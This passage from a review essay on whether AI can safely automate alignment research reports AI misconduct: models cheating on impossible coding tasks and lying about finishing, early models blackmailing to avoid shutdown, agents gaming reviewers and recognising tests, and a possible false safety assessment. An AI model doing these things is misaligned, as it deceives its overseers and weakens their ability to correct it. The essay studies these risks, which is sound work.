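Africa acknowledges that there is little hard evidence about formalization and identifies no good benchmark for it. The case about strategic judgment is based mostly on the fact that even people who expect AI to automate experiments haven't claimed that it will take over this skill too. Most models' poor scores on TASTE are consistent with that case. But the forecast could fail suddenly if a new way to check claims about alignment turned much formalization into ordinary technical work. Africa also raises the possibility that people use taste only as a shortcut because they can't search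 through many options, so an AI that can might not need it.

Africa advises against paying for people who mainly implement experiments and recommends spending heavily on senior researchers with good taste. This increases J in the CES formula. Doubling both the number of people who can judge well and the execution available to them doubles output for any value of σ. Increasing J quickly is hard, though, because these researchers take years to train and AI companies compete for them.

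The remaining bottleneck may be institutions rather than a skill. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutions able to use automated research. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will get more productive as AI gets more capable, and so keep up with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months.

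If that is right, part of the 20 hours in the example isn't thinking time. A week's wait for access to a model, for instance, would be just as long with a cleverer assistant. Africa mentions some evidence consistent with this. Anthropic said that a lack of context and tools still stopped AI from doing more of its staff's work, and it responded by writing more shared documents and building more tools. But this example also shows that an organization can remove some structural obstacles fairly easily.

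Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, citing the two rejected agent-written papers as part of their evidence. A wider gap would be especially bad for alignment, because so many of its judgment tasks are open-ended.

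However, they don't treat bottlenecks as permanent. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery but leave clinical trials as slow as ever. Once they identify such a bottleneck, they ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. An alignment team could ask the same about its own slow steps, for example whether a better test would let two researchers settle in an afternoon what they now argue about for a month.

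### The race with capabilities research

A 5x speedup in alignment research would be a great success if AI sped up only that field, but AI also speeds up capabilities research, which may need less human judgment. Suppose that judgment takes up 5% of the time in capabilities research and 20% in alignment research. By Amdahl's law, AI could then speed up capabilities research by at most 20x and alignment research by at most 5x.

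| Execution becomes | Capabilities research | Alignment research | Capabilities speedup relative to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x faster | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.1 |
| 10x faster | 6.9x | 3.6x | 1.9 |
| 100x faster | 16.8x | 4.8x | 3.5 |
| Instantaneous | 20x | 5x | 4 |

While AI help is modest, the two fields speed up by nearly the same amount. The difference appears later, when execution is so fast that judgment takes up most of the remaining time. Early speedups are therefore a poor guide to whether alignment research will keep pace, and they could easily mislead a developer.

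How much this matters depends on whether developers wait for the alignment work. Suppose that without AI it would take a year to build the next system and a year to work out how to align it. At the two ceilings, building takes 18 days and alignment 73. Waiting would add 55 days per generation, which might be acceptable, but a developer that doesn't wait can build four generations in the time it takes to align one.

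The shares of 5% and 20% are only illustrations. It is plausible that capabilities research has the smaller share because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, its results are usually easier to measure. But capabilities research also has slow steps, such as large training runs. If waiting for these took up another 15% of the time and AI couldn't shorten it, both fields could speed up by at most 5x.

The size of the gap also depends on σ. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, the ceilings fall to about 3.6x for capabilities and 2.0x for alignment. At 0.75 they rise to 8,000x and 125x. A lower σ means a tighter bottleneck, which slows both fields but keeps them closer together. Someone who expects tight bottlenecks therefore has less reason to hope for a burst of alignment research, but also less reason to fear that capabilities will get far ahead of it.

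This view offers limited comfort, because an AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. Jones points out that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, since building something valuable requires every link to work, while breaking just one can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone break into the financial system or a virology lab, even if its poor research taste kept it from contributing much to alignment.

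## The view that human judgment is too unreliable to fill the gap

The weakest-link argument concerns how much judgment people can supply, and it assumes that the judgment is good. In the O-ring example, the person did the tenth task at a quality of 0.9. Bowkis and colleagues, writing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt that people can do that well at some of the tasks that matter most to alignment. They argue that people and AI working together could produce a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong, and that the developer could deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed.

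### Failure without sabotage

The argument assumes that no AI is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues also set aside cases in which a team knows it has failed to align the next system. They worry about a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded because neither the people nor the AIs have spotted systematic errors in its research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) discusses a similar view held by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who thinks disaster is more likely to come from "slop", AI work that looks good but isn't, than from scheming.

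An agent that isn't scheming can still cheat on a particular test. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such cases fairly easily, especially when they can run the code, but catching them gets harder when the task has no clear test of success.

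An overall safety assessment depends on two tasks of this sort. The first is judging how much a good result on a proxy reveals about the real system. Researchers use proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity, and misjudging a result makes that piece of research wrong. The second is combining many results into one probability. An error there can make the whole assessment wrong even if every paper in it is right.

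People can supervise a fuzzy task if their judgments are reliable. It is hard to define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses reliably, so they can train an AI to recognize them and check the results. On hard-to-supervise tasks, however, different people make the same mistakes. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. Asking more physicists would only have produced more agreement. The field abandoned the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

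Shared mistakes are also more dangerous than the disagreements Baig and colleagues found among safety researchers, because a team can at least tell from a disagreement that something is uncertain. Baig and colleagues' benchmark measures how often a model agrees with experienced researchers, so it can't show whether those researchers are right.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make systematic errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers might miss more of an AI's errors than a colleague's.

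The most general reason to doubt human judgment is optimization pressure. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of error, and reviewers can recognize 80 of them. Training the agent to win the reviewers' approval discourages those 80 but not the other 20, and may encourage some of those 20 if they make the results look better. The agent's papers seem much cleaner but still contain all the errors that reviewers can't recognize. Human researchers also want approval, but nobody has trained them so intensively to win it.

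Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, described a similar effect in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If a Go program trains only against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. An AI that trains against a fallible human judge could likewise become good at satisfying the judge and worse at research.

Agents may also make alien mistakes, which a human researcher would be unlikely to make and a reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. This is easy to fix once someone notices. But models can also recognize authorship from subtle clues in a text, so details that no human reviewer would check might also reveal the test.

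The other three reasons concern the research that reviewers have to check. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors. They will also produce so many papers that the connections between them become hard to trace, which is a separate problem from the pressure on reviewers to hurry. And a method for aligning superintelligence may rely on concepts that people can't understand, in which case no human reviewer could find any flaws in it.

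Bowkis and colleagues base these claims mainly on how AI systems work and how developers train them, and they don't compare how many errors slip through in AI and human research. That would be difficult because someone would first have to find the errors that everyone missed. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the damage to grow once agents design their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in a measure affects every later project that optimizes for it.

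### Ten papers that share an assumption

To show how correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment, Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Suppose each paper reports a result that is certain to appear if Agent N+1 is safe and has a 1/3 chance of appearing if it isn't. Before reading the papers, the team thinks Agent N+1 is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

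If the papers are independent, an unsafe system would produce all ten results with a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is unsafe is then

(1/3)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/3)¹⁰) ≈ 0.002%

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the results would have appeared anyway. An unsafe system would then produce all ten results with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰, or almost exactly 0.1. The chance that the system is unsafe becomes 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

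The table compares this case with one in which the team doubts each paper just as much, but each paper relies on a different theory. Each figure is the chance that the system is unsafe.

| Number of papers | No doubt about the theories | A separate 10% doubt about each paper | One 10% doubt that all the papers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
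| 10 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 9.1% |

If a team with ten papers treated the doubt they share as ten independent doubts, it would underestimate the danger almost 900-fold. After the fifth paper, more research of the same kind barely reduces the danger. Testing the theory would help far more, because cutting the doubt about it from 10% to 1% would lower the chance that the system is unsafe to about 1%.

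A real team wouldn't know the 10% figure and might not notice that its papers shared an assumption. These connections between papers can come from the agents, from reviewers with the same biases or from standard methods. They can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. The team could base its assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an agent selected them, the team would have to trust the agent's judgment about which ones mattered.

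One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior across the board. Four lines of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Taken separately, two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" makes sense if a flaw in one wouldn't also affect the others. But Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from testing the current models and probably some of the evidence from earlier ones.

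One critic of Bowkis and colleagues thinks they worry too much about overconfidence. The critic expects people to notice that some AI research is slop, but not to know which parts, and so to trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would then be wasted work, which weakens the case that mixed teams speed up research but doesn't lead anyone to deploy a dangerous system.

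Careful people might well react this way, but trusting each paper less isn't enough if they still treat the papers as independent. Even if each paper raised the odds that a system was safe by only 10%, a hundred of them would raise the odds almost 14,000-fold.

### Judgment inside routine work

Having people check the judgment calls and leaving the rest to AI might not avoid these problems. Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's authors, objected as a reader of *Alignment is not solved* that all of an agent's work involves judgment, which can't be checked separately. Even an automated search for bad behavior, which looks like a well-defined task, involves deciding which behaviors to look for, how to set up the scenario and what an ambiguous response means.

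Pfau also argued that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, not because individual scientists have great judgment. That protection would largely disappear if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern, but he expected a period in which AI did more and more of the research while people still evaluated the important results. If people kept seeing the same error, they could change the agents' instructions to prevent it. He also thought most of the small judgment calls didn't matter much.

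This is a good answer for errors that people can recognize. A single new instruction can correct every copy of an agent, whereas a bad habit among human scientists may take years to disappear. But it doesn't help with errors that the reviewers share, since they wouldn't notice them. Someone also has to decide which results are important enough to check, and a small choice early in a project can determine whether its result looks important.

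Leike also expected that examples from alignment researchers would be enough to train a human-level AI researcher. Pfau worried that the AI's judgment would become too good for people to understand. An agent that produced many papers' worth of research in a week might develop instincts about what was worth pursuing, as senior scientists do, and be just as unable to explain them. The team would then have to follow instincts it couldn't check or give up much of the agent's speed.

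### Claims that are unsafe to test

In most fields, experiments eventually expose errors that reviewers miss. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains why experiments may not do this for alignment. There is often a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it would do in a person.

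Capabilities researchers can usually get feedback that is fairly direct and fairly safe. For example, a developer that wants an AI to make money can let it trade with a virtual wallet first and a real one later. Alignment researchers can't deploy a misaligned superintelligence and adjust its training after a catastrophe. If they rely instead on whether the research looks good to human evaluators, they are trusting the same human judgment whose reliability is in question.

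How much this matters depends partly on how similar each new system is to the last. *Alignment is not solved* gives an encouraging example of trial and error. Most of the early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were willing, in tests, to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some relatively simple training data, and since Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate of this kind of behavior in its tests has been close to zero. But Leike cautions that this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models do. Anyone reading the transcripts could recognize the blackmail, and nobody had to deploy a dangerous system to discover it.

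### Where human judgment works well

Human judgment has a better record in some fields than in others, and Joe Carlsmith makes a more hopeful case from this in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they only have to check whether a score improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue.

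People have a good record of evaluating normal science, where experts have often reached agreement and made clear progress. Their record on conceptual questions is much weaker, and disagreements can last indefinitely.

Much of alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Other groups can repeat the experiment, propose explanations and test them. Conditions are also better than in most sciences, because researchers can examine a model's internals as well as its behavior and run many experiments at computer speed. At first, Carlsmith wants AI only to match the top human experts, so people wouldn't yet have to judge superhuman work.

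Some alignment research is even easier to evaluate. Chen and colleagues chose problems that a benchmark could score, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about relying on fallible human judges. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes building many more such benchmarks.

All this supports the weak claim well. On the strong claim, Carlsmith and his opponents are closer than they first appear. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to do the most damage at that step. The two sides differ more on whether empirical research can make people better at making that estimate.

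Carlsmith thinks researchers can test how reliably people judge work with an AI's help. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people catch them. They could also test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI to reproduce recent results in that field that the AI has never seen. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments. These tests could reveal which methods fail, but passing would be weaker evidence that a method is safe, because researchers already know the mistakes they plant, and the dangerous mistakes in real alignment research may be ones nobody has thought of.

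Another option is to train AIs to be better at conceptual reasoning. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that this would be dangerous because weakness at such reasoning is a large part of what stops today's slightly misaligned models from becoming schemers. If so, developers would have a reason to leave conceptual work to people for longer, even though people have their weakest record on it.

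### When more reviewers don't help

Asking more people can make up for unreliable judgment, but not for errors that they all miss. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of the errors in a paper. If they miss errors independently of one another, five reviewers together will miss only about 0.2%. But if 20% of the errors are ones that no reviewer can see, five reviewers, or even fifty, will miss at least 20%.

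Reviewers with different training, or outside groups that use different methods, might catch some of that 20%. Better interfaces and more structured discussion could also help. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such improvements but doubt they will be enough, because human judgment has limits that no procedure removes. They conclude that the agents themselves must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. This is the opposite of the idea behind the mixed team, that people supply the judgment AI lacks.

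One way to train such agents is to use easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that practiced predicting the results of existing honesty tests might learn to design a new one. But people would still have to judge whether the new test was any good, and that is the judgment they were trying to replace. With a reliable theory of how skills carry over, they wouldn't need to check each case, but nobody has one yet.

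The other approach is *scalable oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. A team might break a hard question into easier ones, or have two AIs debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the easier questions, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, would still require judgment. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to combine answers that share an assumption.

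Even a single debate can go wrong without any misconduct by the judge. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several tricks that let the dishonest side win and changed the rules to prevent them, but one remained. A debater could make a false argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the flaw was. The honest debater could only insist that a flaw existed, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who really knew of one could point to it. Irving said researchers still have no good solution.

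## The view that the mixed stage will be short

Some researchers expect AI to acquire the missing skills within a few years, which would make teams of people and AI a brief stage between research by people and research by AI. If they are right, the unreliability of human judgment matters less, because that judgment will soon add nothing to the research.

*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2023) divides each field's development into three stages. In the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may help them a little. In the *cyborg period*, people and AI are about equally capable but have different strengths, so a team beats either one alone. In the *AI period*, people add almost nothing to what AI does alone, or make the results worse.

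Fields go through these periods at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never leave it. In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues put alignment research in the human period, programming in the cyborg period and chess in the AI period. By their definitions, alignment research has probably entered the cyborg period since, because Claude does most of the execution on Anthropic's team but agents working alone still produce poor papers.

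### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, drew more precise boundaries in a 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She defined three milestones by what would happen to a field if all the people, or all the AI, disappeared from it.

A field reaches *adequacy* when AI could make progress without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up progress. In the table, the mixed team's output is always 100, and the other figures are invented to show how the milestones differ.

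| Stage | Output of AI alone | Output of people alone | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 30 | 100% | 70% |
| Adequacy | 5 | 20 | 95% | 80% |
| Parity | 16 | 15 | 84% | 85% |
| "Full automation", as Cotra had defined it earlier | 76 | 5 | 24% | 95% |
| Supremacy | 105 | 2 | None, since output rises by 5% | 98% |

The two losses in each row would add up to exactly 100% if people and machines worked separately, like two people picking apples from different trees. Before supremacy they add up to more than 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people, because no tractor or harvester runs a farm by itself. At supremacy the losses add up to less than 100%, because people get in the AI's way.

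Farming also shows that AI can be very useful long before it reaches adequacy. In the CES formula, when σ is 1 or less, output falls to zero if either judgment or execution is missing. Under this formula, AI that only does execution can never reach adequacy, however well it does it.

The mixed stage continues past parity and ends only at supremacy. In the table, the team at parity still produces about six times as much as the AI alone, so removing the people at that point would be a mistake.

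Cotra thought that AI was close to adequacy at AI research but probably hadn't reached it. She expected that if agents replaced everyone at the AI companies, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Probably nobody would notice when AI reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

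She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. Supremacy would follow within another year, because parity would effectively give AI companies millions of researchers instead of thousands. By these estimates, the mixed stage in AI research would end in about five years.

### Chess as a test case

Chess is the best-documented field in which mixed teams have come and gone. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player had a computer's help. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any combination of people and machines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that human–computer teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The players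 reported that they could tell where they were better than their program, even though it was superhuman overall.

In chess, teams of humans and engines, called centaurs, eventually lost their advantage over engines alone. In a major 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur came third. But people were still useful about a decade after a computer beat the world champion. If research followed the same pattern, mixed teams would stay useful for years after AI surpassed the best human researcher.

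One reader of *Cyborg Periods* doubted that chess had reached the AI period, arguing that a person with an engine can always play the engine's move, so the team should never do worse than the engine alone. The replies were that human input costs money and adds noise.

In the cyborg period, a project with a budget of $1,000 does best by spending part of it on people and part on AI. In the AI period, it does best by spending all of it on AI, because moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse. A chess player may still improve slightly on an engine's play, but spending the same money on more hardware would improve it more. Cotra also judges chess by wins per dollar, and regards a person who defers to the engine on every move as deadweight.

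Noise in the person's judgment is a problem because the person has to decide when to overrule the engine. Suppose the person has a better move in 10 of 10,000 positions, recognizes 9 of them, and wrongly overrules the engine in 1% of the rest. The person would then make 9 good overrides and about 100 bad ones. The team would do worse than the engine alone unless the average good override gained more than about 11 times as much as the average bad one lost.

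Shoresh's simulations suggest that the potential for synergy can remain even when one partner is much stronger. They paired Maia, a chess model that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. In principle, the pair had a lot to gain from choosing the right partner for each move, but identifying that partner was harder when one was much stronger. A research team has the same problem, and it usually can't check its choice the way a chess simulation can, by playing out the game.

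### What correspondence chess can show

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines, so almost every serious competitor is a human–AI team. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship final, which ran from 2020 to 2022. Players drew 119 of its 136 games. One player lost 13 of the other 17, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a thread on chess.com. Edwards won only two games, one of them because of a clerical error.

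The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, and the ten players who received them shared the title. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, writes that around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn.

Edwards himself has argued that people still contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes a bishop move from a 2017 game. Engines rated the move poorly for days because it seemed to lose a piece, and they rated it as strong only when he had them analyze the position several moves later. Players who only followed the engine would never have found it.

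But Edwards's best examples come from before the latest engines. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that engines based on neural networks changed everything, and that patient maneuvering may be people's main remaining hope. He tried this in the world final and needed 37 moves to force his opponent to advance one pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. Hardware also seems to matter a lot. Edwards blames the poor results of Russian players in a team event mainly on sanctions that kept them from getting powerful computers.

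People could still be adding something despite all the draws. Most experts believe that perfect play from both sides leads to a draw, and Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* explains why this limits what results can show. If an engine can draw some share of its games against any opponent, that limits how high any opponent can score against it, however well they play. For example, if it could always draw 98% of its games, even a perfect opponent would score at most 51%. In chess's Elo rating system, that is a lead of only 7 points, whereas a lead of 200 points means a score of about 76%.

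Correspondence tournaments also compare teams only with other teams, so they can't show whether a team plays better than an engine alone on the same hardware. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes a boundary between decisions where people still help and those where the engine does at least as well alone. This boundary moved as engines improved.

Chess is good evidence that mixed stages can end, but weaker evidence that they end quickly. Research also has no equivalent of a guaranteed draw. A person who contributes one important idea a year might remain valuable for longer than a chess player who finds one good move.

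### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecast timelines became much shorter in November 2026, after METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the researchers themselves must have sped up by far more than that.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing power for training. For better algorithms alone to double the overall pace of progress, they have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and σ is 1, the speedup is the square root of the increase in labor, so labor has to increase by a factor of about 4 to 9. The easy ideas also run out faster, which raises her estimate to perhaps 10x. Anthropic staff informally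 reported about 12x.

The estimate depends on σ. If σ were 0.5 and labor and experiments were still equally important, extra labor could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. The recent acceleration is therefore some evidence against very tight bottlenecks in capabilities research, if AI caused most of it.

Cotra then considers what happens if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, but thinks METR's report is the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

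*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, came out four days later. Its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

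Their methods give dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Most of the methods rely on recent data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If that company's speedup were temporary or METR had overestimated it, several of the forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

Lifland and colleagues define the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. That is close to Cotra's parity, so people could still be making the team much better. The milestone is easy to confuse with AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which would be closer to supremacy.

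The evidence is also incomplete because a speedup shows how much a company would lose without AI, but not how much it would lose without people. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, removing it would cut the pace by about half. AI would already have reached parity only if agents working without human help could sustain more than half of the current pace. Cotra earlier guessed that they would soon come to a halt. The speedup could grow much larger while people remained essential, as they have in farming.

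Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives 2040 as his median date. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself enormously with a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it could.

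If Erdil's median is right, mixed teams could matter for more than a decade. But a 20% chance that they have only two years is high enough to plan for. Africa's forecast also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's less than it seems to. He predicted that AI would not replace human judgment in formalization within 18 months, a period that ends in September 2027. By then, AI could match people in research as a whole even if people were still much better at formalization.

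### What a short stage would mean for bootstrapping

A short mixed stage could still be decisive. Kulveit and colleagues expect the most important work on reducing existential risk to happen during cyborg periods, because people will be able to do more with AI's help and will know more about what advanced AI is like. Companies will probably also make key decisions about deployment then, and it may be too late to change course once AI is clearly more powerful than people.

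How much a team gets done depends on its speed as well as on how long the stage lasts. One year at 10x would produce as much as ten ordinary years, and a decade at 2x would produce as much as twenty. But if the stage lasted only a year, people would have only that year to learn how the AI fails and to develop their own judgment about its work. The 10x figure is an estimate for capabilities research at one company, and alignment research may speed up less.

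If capabilities research reaches supremacy first, it could continue without waiting for people while alignment research still depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest automating alignment research sooner than AI research as one way to reduce this danger. They also recommend practicing human–AI teamwork in advance, because a good team needs to know the AI's weaknesses and have suitable workflows and interfaces. Researchers could learn much of this in fields where automation is further along.

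AI companies say they will redirect AI labor toward alignment and security when the time comes, but none had committed to a particular share, according to Wiblin's summary of an October 2025 interview with Cotra. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks there might be little time. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The hope is that AIs will work out how to align it during the intelligence explosion, since he thinks no current approach has more than a 50% chance of working.

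Someone would still have to decide when to let the AIs work without people. Wiblin's interview with Cotra for 80,000 Hours describes the dilemma. If people check everything, they slow progress, but if they don't, they may give the AIs the power to take over.

In chess, results eventually showed that people were no longer much help. An alignment team could run a similar test by leaving people out of some projects and comparing the outcomes. One study has already found that human directions did not help agents doing alignment research. But such comparisons work best on crisp tasks. On fuzzy ones, people would have to judge whether the AI's judgment had become better than theirs.

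Cotra's milestones also measure productivity, not trustworthiness. Unlike a chess engine, which has no reason to lose on purpose, a misaligned research AI might have a reason to produce a false safety assessment. Removing the people who check its work would make research faster whether or not the checks were necessary. A company could therefore conclude that its AI had reached supremacy and hand the research over to it while people were still needed to check the work.

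Developers could give themselves more time to make this decision. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast of 2027 assumes no such pause or agreement.

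## Whether human–AI teams outperform humans or AI alone

A field is in its cyborg period only while human–AI teams achieve synergy, meaning they outperform both humans alone and AI alone. In experiments, synergy is much less common than augmentation, which only requires the team to outperform the human alone.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows that a human–AI team can outperform people alone without outperforming the AI alone. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and some of them saw an AI's answer before deciding. People alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In a second task, classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, so this time the team outperformed both.

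### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

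| Experiments included | Team compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing or making images | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| People did better alone than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better alone than people | −0.54 |

The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons. Whether the human or the AI was better at the task made a bigger difference than the type of task. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task may also be good at telling when the AI is wrong. In the hotel experiment, people on their own did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

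The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because the better partner is whichever one did better in the experiment. Outside an experiment, people may not know in advance whether that will be the human or the AI.

Most of the AI in these experiments was also not generative, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* and similar studies of language models had barely begun to appear. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, points out that the loss disappears if the analysis includes only the experiments from 2022–23. However, an update suggests that the loss persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better partner working alone.

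The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The agents could also have made mistakes that the small human checks missed, and the analysis lags behind the newest models because it covers only peer-reviewed papers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes one of the clearest examples of the pattern, a trial with GPT-4. Doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without the model and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%.

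These averages are weaker evidence against human–AI research teams than they seem. In most of the earlier experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question, and the person then chose an answer. A research team would give them different tasks. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work this way in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, teams that divided the work did better on both synergy and augmentation, but they may also have differed from the other teams in other ways.

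### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also use AI advice badly because they don't notice how much of it they already knew. Suppose a person has one clue suggesting that a quantity is 10. The AI has the same clue and an equally good one suggesting 4, so it estimates 7, the best estimate from both clues. But the person assumes that both of the AI's clues are new, averages three clues, and gets (10 + 10 + 4)/3 = 8, which is better than the person's original estimate but worse than the AI's.

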